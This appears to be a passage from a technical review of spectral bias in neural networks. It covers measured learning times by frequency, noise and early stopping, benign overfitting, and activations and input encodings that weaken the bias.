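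A full Fourier transform of the response is infeasible to compute. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so even two frequencies per pixel would give about 10²³⁶ combinations. Researchers have therefore used several indirect measures.

The projection method looks at a single direction p in the space of images, usually the one along which the images vary most. It reduces each image xⱼ to one number, p·xⱼ, and computes

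ŷ(k) = (1/N) · sum of yⱼ e^(−2πik p·xⱼ) over the N images,

where yⱼ is the label. The same formula applied to the network's outputs gives a relative error for each k. Xu and colleagues did this with 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a fully connected tanh network and a convolutional ReLU network on each, and in all four cases the main low-frequency peaks converged first. *Frequency Principle* reports the same order with a separate output for each class and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also mentions similar results for other outputs and directions.

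However, this formula mixes the labels with the distribution of the images. If every label were 1, ŷ(k) would still vary with k, because it would describe how the images are spread along p. A network that has learned only the average label therefore reproduces part of the spectrum. If the images are spread smoothly, that part is largest at low frequencies, so it could account for some of the observed order.

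The filtering method covers all directions at once. It replaces each label with a weighted average of all the labels, where image j has weight e^(−|xᵢ−xⱼ|²/2δ) in the average for image i. This average is the low-frequency part of the label, and the remainder is the high-frequency part. The averaging fades out frequencies above about 1/√δ without a Fourier transform. *Frequency Principle* applies the method to a fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one of them the 16-layer VGG16. For a wide range of δ, the relative error fell much faster for the low-frequency part than for the high-frequency part.

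These networks first learned what an image's label has in common with the labels of similar images, and only later the exceptions. The experiment tests the F-principle only when δ is neither very large nor very small. If δ is very large, the low-frequency part is the average label of the whole dataset, which almost any network learns immediately. If δ is very small, each image has only itself as a neighbour and the high-frequency part vanishes. The distance between two images in pixel space is also a crude measure of their similarity.

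Rahaman and colleagues measured frequency in a third way. They built a matrix whose entries shrink as the distance between two MNIST images grows, and sorted its eigenvectors from largest eigenvalue to smallest. For evenly spaced points on an interval, such eigenvectors resemble waves of increasing frequency, so an eigenvector's rank can stand in for its frequency. With noisy labels, the network learned the components along low-rank-number eigenvectors first. This measure adapts to the data, but like filtering, it relies on distances in pixel space.

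Inputs made of bits need another definition of frequency. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, use the Fourier transform for strings of bits, whose "waves" are parities. A parity records whether a chosen set of bits contains an even or odd number of ones, and its frequency is the size of the set. The parity of the whole string has the highest frequency, since it changes whenever any bit flips. *Frequency Principle* uses this to explain why networks generalise poorly on the parity function but well on most images, whose labels vary mainly at low frequencies.

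Belis and colleagues still call the F-principle a "spectral bias hypothesis" and note that the Fourier spectrum of a large model is often accessible only indirectly. The evidence for image classifiers depends on such indirect measures. They agree on the order in which networks learn frequencies, but none gives a learning time that we could compare with an eigenvalue.

### Data on a curve

Real data often fill only a small part of the input space, and the shape of that part affects which functions are hard to learn. Rahaman and colleagues showed this with points on a closed curve in the plane. Each point has a position z between 0 and 1 along the curve, and lies at angle 2πz and distance 1 + ½ sin(2πLz) from the centre. The curve is a circle when L = 0 and a flower with L petals otherwise. The target was a sum of ten waves with 20 to 200 oscillations around the curve, and the network received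 only the two coordinates of each point.

They trained the network on the same targets with 0 petals (a circle), 4, 10 and 16. The more petals the curve had, the sooner the high frequencies appeared and the faster the loss fell. On the circle, one oscillation of the fastest wave covers about 0.03 units of length. The curve with 16 petals is much longer, and the same oscillation covers about 0.25 units along the sides of its petals, so the network's output has to change only about an eighth as fast across the plane there.

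In a second version, the network had to classify each point by whether a single wave was above or below a threshold. Accuracy again rose with the number of petals. With 200 oscillations and 20 petals, two networks that differed only in their random starting weights both classified almost every point on the curve correctly, but their classifications differed greatly elsewhere in the plane.

Frequency along the data can therefore differ greatly from frequency in the input space. A network may easily learn a function that oscillates quickly along the data if the function varies slowly across the input space. This is another reason to be careful with image data, where nobody knows the exact shape of the set the images form.

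### Measured and predicted learning times

On a circle or a sphere, the frequencies are well defined and the kernel theory predicts how learning time grows with frequency. Basri and colleagues tested this prediction by training networks on one wave at a time and counting the epochs, or passes through the data, until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. For the circle, they trained two-layer networks with 4,000 neurons on 1,001 points. They also trained deep networks with 256 neurons per layer, including residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. The inputs for the deep networks were points on a circle or sphere placed at a random angle in 30-dimensional space.

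| data | network | fitted growth | predicted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| circle | two-layer, no biases (even k) | k^2.15 | k² |
| circle | two-layer, with biases | k^1.94 | k² |
| circle | five hidden layers | k^1.94 | k² |
| circle | residual, ten hidden layers | k^2.11 | k² |
| sphere | two-layer, no biases (even k) | k^2.74 | about k³ |
| sphere | two-layer, with biases | k^2.87 | about k³ |
| sphere | residual, ten hidden layers | k^3.13 | about k³ |

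All seven exponents are within 0.3 of the prediction. The experiments also confirmed that a network without biases cannot learn odd frequencies above 1. The error on these frequencies had hardly fallen when Basri's group stopped training, after 1,800 iterations on the circle and 40,000 on the sphere. With cross-entropy loss, which the theory does not cover, a residual network gave an exponent of 2.34.

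Basri and colleagues multiplied each predicted curve by a constant to fit the measurements, so the comparison tests how learning time grows with frequency, but not the absolute learning time. At very low frequencies, learning took slightly longer than predicted, which they attribute to the random starting weights.

The deep networks' agreement with the theory is the most surprising result in the table, since the theory assumes a single, very wide hidden layer. This agreement makes it more plausible that the early experiments with deep networks reflect the same effect as in shallow ones. But it holds for single waves on evenly spaced data, which is a very regular setting, and depth may still matter for other targets.

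Even for simple targets, the predicted training times can be far off. Basri and colleagues trained a network on a sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the slower wave after 50 epochs and the whole curve after about 22,000, a ratio of 440. The eigenvalues for a two-layer network on the circle predict a ratio of only about 15 for fitting both waves to the same relative accuracy. Requiring a closer fit for the second wave would increase the predicted ratio, but hardly by the factor of about 30 needed to match the experiment. So the theory predicts the order of learning more reliably than the ratio of the times.

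### A scaling test for two-layer networks

Zhang and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to their own theory. The target was sin(kπx) on [−1, 1], which completes k oscillations, and the network had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with evenly spaced kinks at the start. They trained the output weights and the kinks by gradient descent. The width n was k², k³ or k⁴, and the step size was 1/n. They followed the part of the error that matches the target,

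E(t) = |∫ (h(x, t) − f(x)) f(x) dx|.

If E decays exponentially and the learning time grows as k^p, the curves of k^p · ln E for different k should coincide. The value of p that makes them coincide shows how the learning time grows with k.

They repeated the test with two sets of initial output weights. In the first, the weights alternated between ½ and −½. In the second, neuron i had the weight ½cos(i). The difference matters because the stronger lower bounds on the learning time require the squared weights to vary little from one neuron to the next.

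| width n | alternating weights: lower bound | alternating weights: fitted | cosine weights: lower bound | cosine weights: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k² | k | k^1.61 | k | k^1.59 |
| k³ | k^1.5 | k^1.82 | k | k^1.75 |
| k⁴ | k² | k^1.87 | k | k^1.90 |

Five of the six fitted exponents are above their lower bounds. The exception is 1.87 for alternating weights at width k⁴, where the bound is k². This is consistent with the bound, which contains an unknown constant and applies only to sufficiently wide networks. But if the bound's assumptions hold, the exponent must rise to at least 2 at higher frequencies.

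Training was about as slow with cosine weights as with alternating weights, although the proven bound for cosine weights is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their proof overestimates the effect of uneven weights. If so, the condition on the squared weights is needed for the proof but makes little difference in training.

The estimate from the gradient equations predicts growth of about k² when the kinks can move. The widest networks come closest to this, as expected, because the estimate assumes that the output weights stay near their initial size. For a close fit, the sizes of the output weights must add up to at least 4πk², the wave's total change of slope. With k² neurons, their average size has to grow from about ½ or less to at least 12.6. With k⁴ neurons, it needs to be only about 0.5 for k = 5 and 0.16 for k = 9.

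### What moving the kinks changes

To see how much the moving kinks help, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with fixed kinks, alternating weights and width k⁴. The learning time grew as about k^3.5, so doubling the frequency multiplied it by about 11, compared with 3.7 when the kinks could move.

The theory for fixed kinks predicts k⁴. The difference is not very informative, since this fit used only three frequencies, k = 5, 7 and 9. The exponent should also be lower early in training, because the wave sin(kπx) is not exactly one of the network's modes. Its slope is not zero at the left end of the interval, so it contains small amounts of many lower-frequency modes. These decay first, so the error initially falls faster than the fourth-power law predicts.

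The gradient equations also give an estimate of the absolute training times. With a step size of 1/n, reducing the error for k = 9 to 37% takes about 1.3 million steps if the kinks are fixed and 6,400 if they move. For k = 90, it takes about 13 billion and 640,000 steps, respectively. Moving the kinks weakens the smoothing but does not remove it, so the kinks still receive a weaker signal from a faster wave.

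Fitting a sine wave also requires little movement of the kinks, because the wave bends throughout the interval and the kinks should stay spread out. The test therefore measures the benefit of small shifts and cannot show whether training would gather the kinks around a steep step. Zhang and colleagues doubt that training would gather them efficiently, because evenly spread neurons capture too little of the high-frequency information needed to move the kinks to the right places, and clustered kinks make the Gram matrix even worse conditioned.

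Adam did not remove the bias either. Early in training, the learning time for the same three frequencies grew as about k², much as with ordinary gradient descent. This makes sense because, although Adam rescales the step for each parameter separately, neighbouring neurons have nearly the same gradients and so receive nearly the same rescaling. High frequencies depend on the small differences between those neurons, which this rescaling does little to amplify.

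### Learning order and final accuracy

Most of these experiments stop at a modest accuracy. Basri and colleagues counted a wave as learned at 5% error, and Xu and colleagues ended the colour scale in their plots at the same level. Zhang and colleagues based several of their fits on the first 2,000 epochs. If the error keeps decaying exponentially, reaching 0.005% takes only about 3.3 times as long as reaching 5%, so the network would learn frequencies to higher accuracy in the same order as it learns them to 5%.

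Rounding can change this. In the single-precision least-squares tests, it limited the fit of the steep step to a typical error of about 0.01, on a curve that rises from −1.53 to 1.53. An experiment that stops at 5% would not detect such a limit. A network that has not learned a fast wave after 80,000 steps may just need more time. To tell whether rounding or training time is the limit, one would have to train the same network in single and double precision until the error stops falling. If training time is the limit, the errors of the two runs should stay close and keep falling, whereas with a rounding limit the single-precision run should stop improving first.

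## Tests with noisy data

A shallow network's difficulty with high frequencies can be an advantage when the data are noisy. Random measurement errors jump from one sample to the next, so much of their energy lies at high frequencies that the network cannot fit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this low-pass behaviour protects shallow networks to some extent against noise and overfitting (fitting the noise in the training data as if it were signal). The protection comes from the same cut-off that blurs steep steps, so it has the same limits.

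### Lost signal and kept noise

Suppose each of N samples equals the target plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². A truncated fit estimates the coefficient of each kept mode by averaging the samples, weighted by the mode. If the mode has a mean square of one, the noise in this average has variance σ²/N. This is the same for slow and fast modes, because independent noise is on average equally strong at every frequency. With m kept modes, the mean squared error against the true target is therefore about

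(mean square of the target in the discarded modes) + σ²m/N.

Lowering the cut-off ratio η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second.

Truncation is one kind of spectral filtering, in which a method multiplies the data's component in mode k by a factor qₖ between 0 and 1. If sₖ² is the target's mean square in that mode, the error becomes

sum of (1 − qₖ)²sₖ² + (σ²/N) · sum of qₖ².

Truncation sets each qₖ to 0 or 1. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives qₖ = λₖ/(λₖ + ρ), where ρ is the strength of the penalty. Gradient flow stopped at time t gives qₖ = 1 − e^(−λₖt). *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on the error of kernel methods, with a noise term of this form.

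### A thousand noisy samples

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 samples of the target cos(3πx) − sin(πx) on [−1, 1], adding noise drawn uniformly from [−0.5, 0.5]. They fitted the samples with 1,000 evenly spaced ReLU neurons at three cut-off ratios, and with 1,000 hat functions. The table compares their measured errors with the formula's predictions, which are not in the paper but follow from the eigenvalues and the noise variance, σ² = 1/12.

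| fit | modes kept | predicted lost signal | predicted noise | measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| network, η = 10⁻³ | 3 | 0.76 | 0.0003 | 0.760 |
| network, η = 10⁻⁶ | 19 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0022 |
| network, η = 10⁻⁹ | 106 | below 10⁻⁶ | 0.0088 | 0.0095 |
| hats, any of the three | 1,000 | close to 0 | 0.056 | 0.059 |

The formula works well in all four cases. The errors in the two middle rows are 0.0005 and 0.0007 above the prediction, but random variation in the noise typically shifts them by about 0.0005 and 0.0012. For the hats, the prediction is ⅔σ² instead of σ² because the fit joins neighbouring noisy samples with straight lines. Between samples, it averages two independent errors, which partly cancel.

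At η = 10⁻³ the fit contains almost no noise, but it also loses the wave cos(3πx), which adds 0.5 to the error. Most of the remaining 0.26 comes from the constant c, which three modes cannot fully cancel. At η = 10⁻⁶ the network is 26 times as accurate as the hats. By the same formula, about 15 modes would be best for this target, so a cut-off of 10⁻⁶ happens to be close to ideal.

The comparison is unfair to the grid, because anyone trying to smooth out noise would use fewer hats than samples. With 21 hats, the textbook grid error is about 0.0006 and the noise term about 0.0018, for a total of 0.0023, almost the same as the network's best result. The network's advantage comes from fitting about 20 numbers instead of 1,000, which a coarser grid does just as well.

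Zhang and colleagues also trained the network with Adam, which gave an error of 0.0037 in single precision and 0.0035 in double. If all of this error is noise, the network had fitted the equivalent of about 43 modes. The two errors are close, which suggests that training time, not rounding, limited the fit.

A further test, in double precision, used 1,500 basis functions for 1,000 samples, so there were more unknowns than data. The network again gave a much more stable fit than the hat functions. The extra neurons matter little, since a cut-off of 10⁻⁶ still keeps 19 modes. But the cut-off has to be well above rounding error. Under the default rule η = nε, a network of 1,500 neurons in double precision would keep nearly 800 modes and fit most of the noise.

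Higher precision can therefore make a noisy fit worse. With 1,000 neurons and a cut-off at machine precision, single precision keeps 32 modes, and the predicted noise error is 0.0027. Double precision keeps all 1,000 modes, so the network produces the same curve as the hat functions, with about 20 times the error of single precision.

### Early stopping

Stopping gradient descent early also keeps out noise, because it acts much like a cut-off. The gradient-flow filter qₖ falls gradually from 1 to 0 instead of all at once, but this hardly affects the total noise. When eigenvalues fall as k⁻⁴, the sum of qₖ² is within 1% of the number of modes with λₖ above 1/t.

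The noise therefore slowly reappears in the fit. The noise error grows tenfold only when the network fits ten times as many modes, which takes 10,000 times as many steps with fixed neurons and about 100 times as many if the kinks can move.

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on R*, derive both the best stopping time and the result of not stopping. They study very wide two-layer ReLU networks with one input, in which all the weights are trained but barely change. The eigenvalues of the tangent kernel then fall as k⁻², so training has fitted about √t modes by time t. Lai and colleagues prove that stopping at a time proportional to N^(2/3) gives an error of order N^(−2/3), the best rate any method can guarantee for the targets they consider. This matches the noise formula, since about N^(1/3) fitted modes contribute σ²N^(1/3)/N = σ²N^(−2/3).

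If training on evenly spaced samples continues beyond a time of order N² log N, the network almost exactly joins the noisy points with straight lines, differing from those lines by at most order √(log N)/N². The error then stays above a fixed level however many samples there are. A ReLU network trained this long therefore loses its resistance to noise and ends up with nearly the same curve as the hat functions.

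Early stopping also works with more than one input variable. *Learning Lipschitz Functions by GD-trained Shallow Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, for targets whose slope is bounded, the error falls at the optimal rate, N^(−2/(2+d)), where N is the number of training points and d the number of input variables. With ten input variables, halving the error takes 64 times as much data. For classification, *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021) shows that shallow ReLU networks approach the lowest possible error rate as data and width grow, if training stops in time. It also gives an example with one input variable in which no classifier that follows the labels too closely from point to point can reach that error rate.

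Many practitioners stop training early without intending to, because they often stop once a classifier labels every training example correctly, which can happen long before its loss reaches zero. They then report that the network overfits without harm. Lai and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and photographs, replacing up to 60% of the labels with random ones. With clean labels, the network reached perfect training accuracy at about the same time as its best test accuracy. The more labels they corrupted, the later perfect training accuracy came after the best test accuracy.

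### Noise at a chosen frequency

If spectral bias protects against noise, the protection should depend on the noise's frequency. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on MNIST images of two handwritten digits. The target was 0 for one digit and 1 for the other, plus a noise wave β·sin(k‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean norm of the image's pixel values. They trained their six-layer ReLU network on the noisy targets and measured its error on other images with clean targets.

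Low-frequency noise (k = 0.1) caused a lasting increase in the error on clean targets, and the increase grew with the noise's amplitude β. The network learned this noise as readily as the digits. With high-frequency noise, the error fell early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. The minimum error hardly depended on the amplitude. With noise built mostly from the high-frequency eigenvectors of the image-similarity matrix, the error reached its minimum at around step 200, before the network had fitted the higher components of the noise.

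This noise is a fixed function of the image, unlike random measurement error, so the experiment is a clean test of frequency but a poor guide to how much random noise would hurt. The formula for random noise already includes the split between low and high frequencies. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the noise had a total variance of 1/12, and 19 of the 1,000 modes let through only 2% of it, giving an error of about 0.0016. If the noise had drifted slowly, like the error of a badly calibrated sensor, all of it could have fallen in those 19 modes, raising the error to about 0.083.

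The filter removes high-frequency parts of the signal along with the noise, as the same cut-off of 10⁻⁶ did in the noiseless least-squares tests. The samples' high-frequency components alone don't show whether they are signal or noise, so choosing η or the stopping time requires outside knowledge or separate validation data. Calling a shallow network "robust to noise" therefore assumes that the signal is low-frequency and the noise is high-frequency.

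### When the network fits the noise exactly

Large networks often fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Strictly, overfitting is benign if the error against the true target goes to zero as the number of samples grows, tempered if the error settles at a level set by the noise, and catastrophic if it is far worse than that. The straight-line fit is tempered, with an error of about ⅔σ².

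Most proofs of benign overfitting require the input dimension to grow with the number of samples, N. For a fixed dimension, Haas and colleagues prove that overfitting with ordinary kernels, including the tangent kernels of ReLU networks, leaves an error of at least a constant times the noise variance σ², even if the model fits only a fixed fraction of the noise. A smooth curve that passes through a noisy point is also wrong in a neighbourhood around it. Each neighbourhood fills about 1/N of the domain, so the errors around all N points cover a fixed share of it, however large N becomes.

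Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues extend this beyond kernels in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026). They consider every function that fits the data exactly and keeps the total size of its derivatives within a fixed factor of the smallest possible. For a range of smoothness measures, the error of all these functions stays above a positive constant as data accumulate. This constant shrinks as the allowed factor grows, so the error of an exact fit can approach zero only if the function becomes much rougher than necessary as data accumulate.

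Haas and colleagues found a way to produce such functions. They add to a smooth kernel a very narrow bump of height ρ. Bumps centred on different samples do not overlap, so they add ρ to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix K and change nothing else. Fitting the data exactly then means solving

(K + ρI)α = y,

where I is the identity matrix, y the list of noisy samples and α the list of weights. This is also the equation for ridge regression with the smooth kernel. The smooth part of the fit is therefore the filtered curve, with factors λₖ/(λₖ + ρ), and the bumps add a narrow spike at each sample to make up the difference. The network stores the noise where almost no new input will fall.

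Haas and colleagues get the same effect from a neural network by adding a small, fast wave to the activation function, with an amplitude of about 0.014 and an angular frequency of 100 in their experiment. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 neurons on 15 points on a circle. The target was the first coordinate, x₁, and the training labels included noise of variance 0.25. Overfitting raised the plain ReLU network's test error. The modified network fitted every noisy point and still came close to the lowest possible test error. The small waves in its neurons added up at the training points and cancelled out between those points. Removing the waves from the trained network left a smooth curve close to the target.

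This result contradicts the usual account of spectral bias. The modified network learns high frequencies quickly, including the noise, yet it predicts better than the ReLU network, which learns them slowly but spreads each error across the gap to the next sample. However, the test used only 15 points and one simple target, and other amplitudes and frequencies worked less well.

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, show that networks with the ordinary ReLU can also overfit benignly, given suitable starting weights. A small share of the neurons start with random normal weights and learn the target. The others fit the remaining noise, and each is active at first only on a tiny cap of the sphere where the inputs lie. The proof covers networks of finite width and all sufficiently late training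 times, including the limit where the network fits every sample exactly.

The conditions are extreme, though. For 1,000 points on a circle and a 10% chance of failure, the formula in the proof gives caps with a radius of about 10⁻⁸, less than the rounding error of single precision for coordinates near 1. Training time grows roughly as N³. Larger caps may well work in practice, but standard random initialisation is very different from the one in the proof, so the result does not explain why ordinary networks sometimes overfit harmlessly.

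### Large steps and deeper networks

A network whose kinks move a long way may avoid fitting the noise for a different reason. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can settle only where the loss surface is flat enough, because at a sharp minimum each step overshoots and the error grows. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that for two-layer networks with one input, solutions that pass through noisy points are sharp. With N samples, gradient descent can settle on these solutions only if the step size is at most of order 1/N², or about one millionth for 1,000 samples.

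When gradient descent takes larger steps, its stable solutions have a bounded total change of slope. If their training error also falls below the noise variance σ², their error away from the ends of the interval is of order N^(−4/5) for N training points, up to logarithmic factors. No kernel method can match this rate for the same class of targets. In experiments, larger steps gave smoother curves with fewer kinks. So training need not stop early to avoid fitting the noise, although the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a good solution.

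Depth also seems to matter. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 photographs of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,400 of cars with random labels. Shallow networks and models with fixed features became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks hardly got worse, and reached their best accuracy after fitting every random label. They also describe a kernel for which training to the end gives better results than stopping at any earlier time, but their analysis requires the number of inputs to grow in proportion to the number of samples. They leave open how deep networks acquire a similar property.

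In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) draw a deep ReLU network at random from all those that fit the data, including the corrupted labels, instead of training one. If a much smaller network can represent the target, the random network is still likely to be close to the target. The bound on the probability of a wrong prediction grows in proportion to the width times the share of corrupted labels. This product is 1 for a width of 100 with 1% of labels corrupted, so the bound is informative only for narrow networks or few corrupted labels.

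### Deliberate changes to the inputs

All these tests add noise to the target values, not the inputs, so they give no evidence about adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to alter the output as much as possible. Random changes to an input mostly miss the direction in which the output is most sensitive. For an image with 784 pixels, a small change in that direction alters the output about 28 times as much as a typical random change of the same length. A network can average out random label noise very well and still have steep slopes that an attacker could exploit.

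Spiky solutions are also risky because they output the noisy label at each training point, so moving a nearby input slightly onto the spike changes the prediction by the full size of the noise. Qiao and colleagues give spikiness and lack of robustness as reasons to avoid exact fits, even when the overfitting is benign.

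## Tests that change the activation, scale, inputs or depth

If the rapid decay of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues causes spectral bias, making the eigenvalues more equal should weaken the bias, while changes that preserve their ratios should not. Researchers have tried replacing the activation function, enlarging the weights, transforming the inputs, adding layers and changing the optimizer. Few of these experiments change only one thing, so other differences between the networks often affect the results too.

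### Hat-shaped neurons

The most direct test replaces the ReLU with the Hat activation, which Hong and colleagues define as a tent of height 1 between 0 and 2. Since a Hat is a combination of three ReLUs, a ReLU network with three times as many neurons can produce every curve that a Hat network can. Any advantage of the Hat must therefore come from how easily training finds the curve.

The first experiment trained two-layer networks with 8,000 neurons on sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x) between −π and π. With ReLU and tanh, the error fell first in sin(x) and last in sin(5x). With the Hat activation, there was no such order. However, the Hat network's initial weights were eight times as large as the others'. With those weights, a typical hat was about 2.5 wide, twice the wavelength of sin(5x), whereas the theory of equal eigenvalues assumes hats only two grid cells wide. A rough calculation suggests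 that if neurons this wide were held fixed, sin(5x) would still take tens of times longer to learn than sin(x). The larger weights let the hidden layer learn faster, which probably explains part of the Hat network's result.

A later, fairer test used the same learning rate and range of initial weights for the ReLU and Hat networks, but multiplied the Hat network's input by 100 to make the hats narrow. The target was a slow wave in two inputs, plus noise in the form of a wave with two to five times the frequency. The ReLU network's error against the clean target depended strongly on the frequency of the noise, while the Hat network's error changed in nearly the same way during training at every noise frequency. The Hat network therefore learned fast noise as readily as slow noise, so it did not get the protection that early stopping gives a ReLU network.

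Even narrow hats should leave some spectral bias when there are many inputs. As with ReLUs, only neurons aligned with a wave's ridges can help fit it, which multiplies the learning time by ω^(d−1) for d inputs and angular frequency ω. With two inputs, a wave with five times the frequency should take about five times as long to learn, compared with 3,125 times for fixed ReLU neurons. With ten inputs, it should take hats about two million times as long.

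Hong and colleagues also repeated Rahaman and colleagues' test with ten waves and six layers. The ReLU network's training loss was about 10⁻³ after 80,000 epochs, while the Hat network's was 10⁻²² after 800, even though its initial learning rate was 100 times smaller. In another test, a two-layer Hat network with 25,000 neurons fitted 1,000 samples of a target containing sin(203x) with an error of about 10⁻¹³. This must be the error at the samples, because the network is piecewise linear with at most 75,000 kinks, and no such function can stay within 10⁻⁵ of the target everywhere. The test shows that training can fit rapidly varying data almost to machine precision, but not that the network is equally accurate between the samples.

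### Gated ReLU neurons

Another way to make neurons local is to multiply each ReLU by a window. Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, places overlapping hat-shaped windows along [0, 1] and assigns one or more ReLUs to each. A neuron overlaps only with neurons in its own window and the two next to it. The products are piecewise quadratic, so windowing, unlike switching to the Hat, also changes which curves the network can produce.

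All windows away from the ends are alike, so the Gram matrix repeats the same small block along its diagonal. This makes its eigenvalues easy to calculate. With one ReLU per window, they are proportional to

11/15 + (4/15) cos ζ,

where ζ rises from near 0 for the slowest waves to π for the fastest that the windows can resolve. The learning rate therefore falls only from 1 to 7/15, however many windows there are. Effects at the ends of the interval raise the full condition number to about 34, compared with 1.7 × 10¹⁰ for 256 ordinary ReLUs. With two ReLUs per window the condition number is 190, and with four it is over 9,000. Dolean therefore recommends adding windows instead of adding neurons to each window.

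To test this, she fitted a sum of ten sine waves with 1 to 10 oscillations, training only the output weights by plain gradient descent. She measured how long each wave took to reach 90% of its final height. With 64 ordinary ReLUs, the slowest wave took 190,000 times as long as the fastest. With 64 gated ReLUs, it took 4.5 times as long, and this ratio stayed between 2.8 and 6.6 for five different targets.

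The ordinary network's highest-frequency wave reached only 58% of its correct height. Dolean attributes this to a lack of approximation power, but the training or the solver is a more likely cause, because 64 evenly spaced kinks can reproduce more than 99% of this wave by the textbook estimate of grid error.

The gated network kept its advantage when Dolean trained all the weights. Within 4,250 steps, it had learned all ten waves to 90% of their height, while the ordinary network had learned only the slowest one. However, the gated network handles only one input, and it does not remove the bias when the loss measures the slope of the curve, as in some methods for differential equations.

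### Smoother activations and larger weights

Hats and gates make the eigenvalues more equal. Smooth activations do the opposite, so they should fit sharp features worse than the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared the ReLU, sine, tanh, and the first and second derivatives of tanh on the target

f(x) = 1/(1 + 3600(x − 0.2)²),

a narrow peak that falls to half its height within 1/60 of its centre. Each network had 512 neurons of the form σ(wx + b), with w and b drawn at random between −1 and 1, and all calculations used double precision. The ReLU gave the best fit, both when they solved for the output weights directly and when they trained everything with Adam. The second derivative of tanh, whose eigenvalues decay more slowly than those of the other smooth activations, came next.

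The effect is severe in the sine network. Its slopes lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron completes less than a third of an oscillation across the interval. By a rough estimate, only about eight modes have eigenvalues above rounding error, so 512 sine neurons can fit little more than a polynomial of degree seven can. The ReLU network, by contrast, has about 256 kinks inside the interval, four of them across the width of the peak.

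This comparison depends on the size of the weights, so Zhang and colleagues also drew the slopes w from a wider range, −s to s, using neurons σ(w(x + b)). This is equivalent to stretching the target by a factor of s before fitting it with slopes between −1 and 1. The peak becomes s times as wide, and the eigenvalues decay more slowly. For sine, tanh and the first derivative of tanh, the trained fits were good at s = n/2 and s = n, where n is the network's width, but worse at s = 3n/2. For the second derivative of tanh, which is about twice as steep, they were already worse at s = n.

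The number of modes explains the limit for sine. An interval of length 2 has about 2s/π independent modes with angular frequencies up to s. At s = n this is 0.64n, so n neurons are more than enough. At s = 3n/2 it is 0.95n, so n neurons are barely enough, and the randomly drawn frequencies have gaps. A tanh neuron with a large slope is a step about 2/s wide, and the steps' centres are about 2/n apart. When s exceeds n, the steps become narrower than their spacing, and the fit starts to look like a staircase.

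He and colleagues also observed the lower limit. They used 300 sine neurons with fixed slopes to solve a simple differential equation whose solution contained a wave sin(kπx). The error rose suddenly around k = 30 with s = 100 and around k = 50 with s = 150, close to where kπ exceeds s. With s = 300 the error stayed low throughout the test, and with s = 600 the results became unstable.

For the ReLU, the range of the slopes does not affect the best fit, because the output weights can compensate for any positive rescaling of a neuron. Enlarging all the slopes and biases by the same factor also leaves the ratios between the eigenvalues unchanged. In full training, however, the sizes of the weights still affect how fast the kinks move. Scaling does affect GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, because larger slopes sharpen its rounded corner.

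Training can correct slopes that are too large more easily than slopes that are too small. When He and colleagues trained all the weights of a sine network with 100 neurons, it reached a good fit even if the initial frequencies were too widely spaced for a fit with fixed neurons, but not if they were too low. This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that a network needs some high-frequency components at the start to learn where to put more. However, the best trained network was only about as accurate as the best one with fixed neurons and took much more computation.

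### Fourier features and sine networks

In 2020, researchers in computer graphics began to supply high frequencies in the network's inputs. They wanted networks, called implicit neural representations, that store an image by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. An ordinary ReLU network given only the coordinates produces a blurred image. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) replaced each coordinate x with many waves cos(ωx) and sin(ωx), whose random frequencies ω stay fixed during training.

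This changes which inputs look similar to the network. If the frequencies follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average product of the features for inputs x and x′ is

e^(−s²(x − x′)²/2).

With s = 10, two inputs 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two inputs 0.3 apart have a similarity of 0.01. A large s lets the output change quickly from one point to the next. Combette and colleagues later used the same transformation to make a wave of frequency 20 faster to learn than a constant.

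In the same year, Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, used sine as the activation function in every layer. They multiplied the inputs to the first layer's sines by a large factor, typically 30, and chose the initial weights so that signals kept a similar size from layer to layer. The factor matters because sine alone does not remove the bias. Hong and colleagues point out that if all neurons have the same slope, the functions sin(x + b) are combinations of sin(x) and cos(x), however many neurons there are. They also observed spectral bias in experiments with sine networks.

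In 2026, Dolean described both methods as standard for implicit representations and for solving differential equations. Later work has mostly refined the choice of frequencies, and *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) lists several examples. WIRE (2023) uses wavelets, which are short bursts of oscillation, and FINER (2024) uses sines whose frequency varies with their input. Kania and colleagues (2025) match the initial frequencies to the spectrum of the target.

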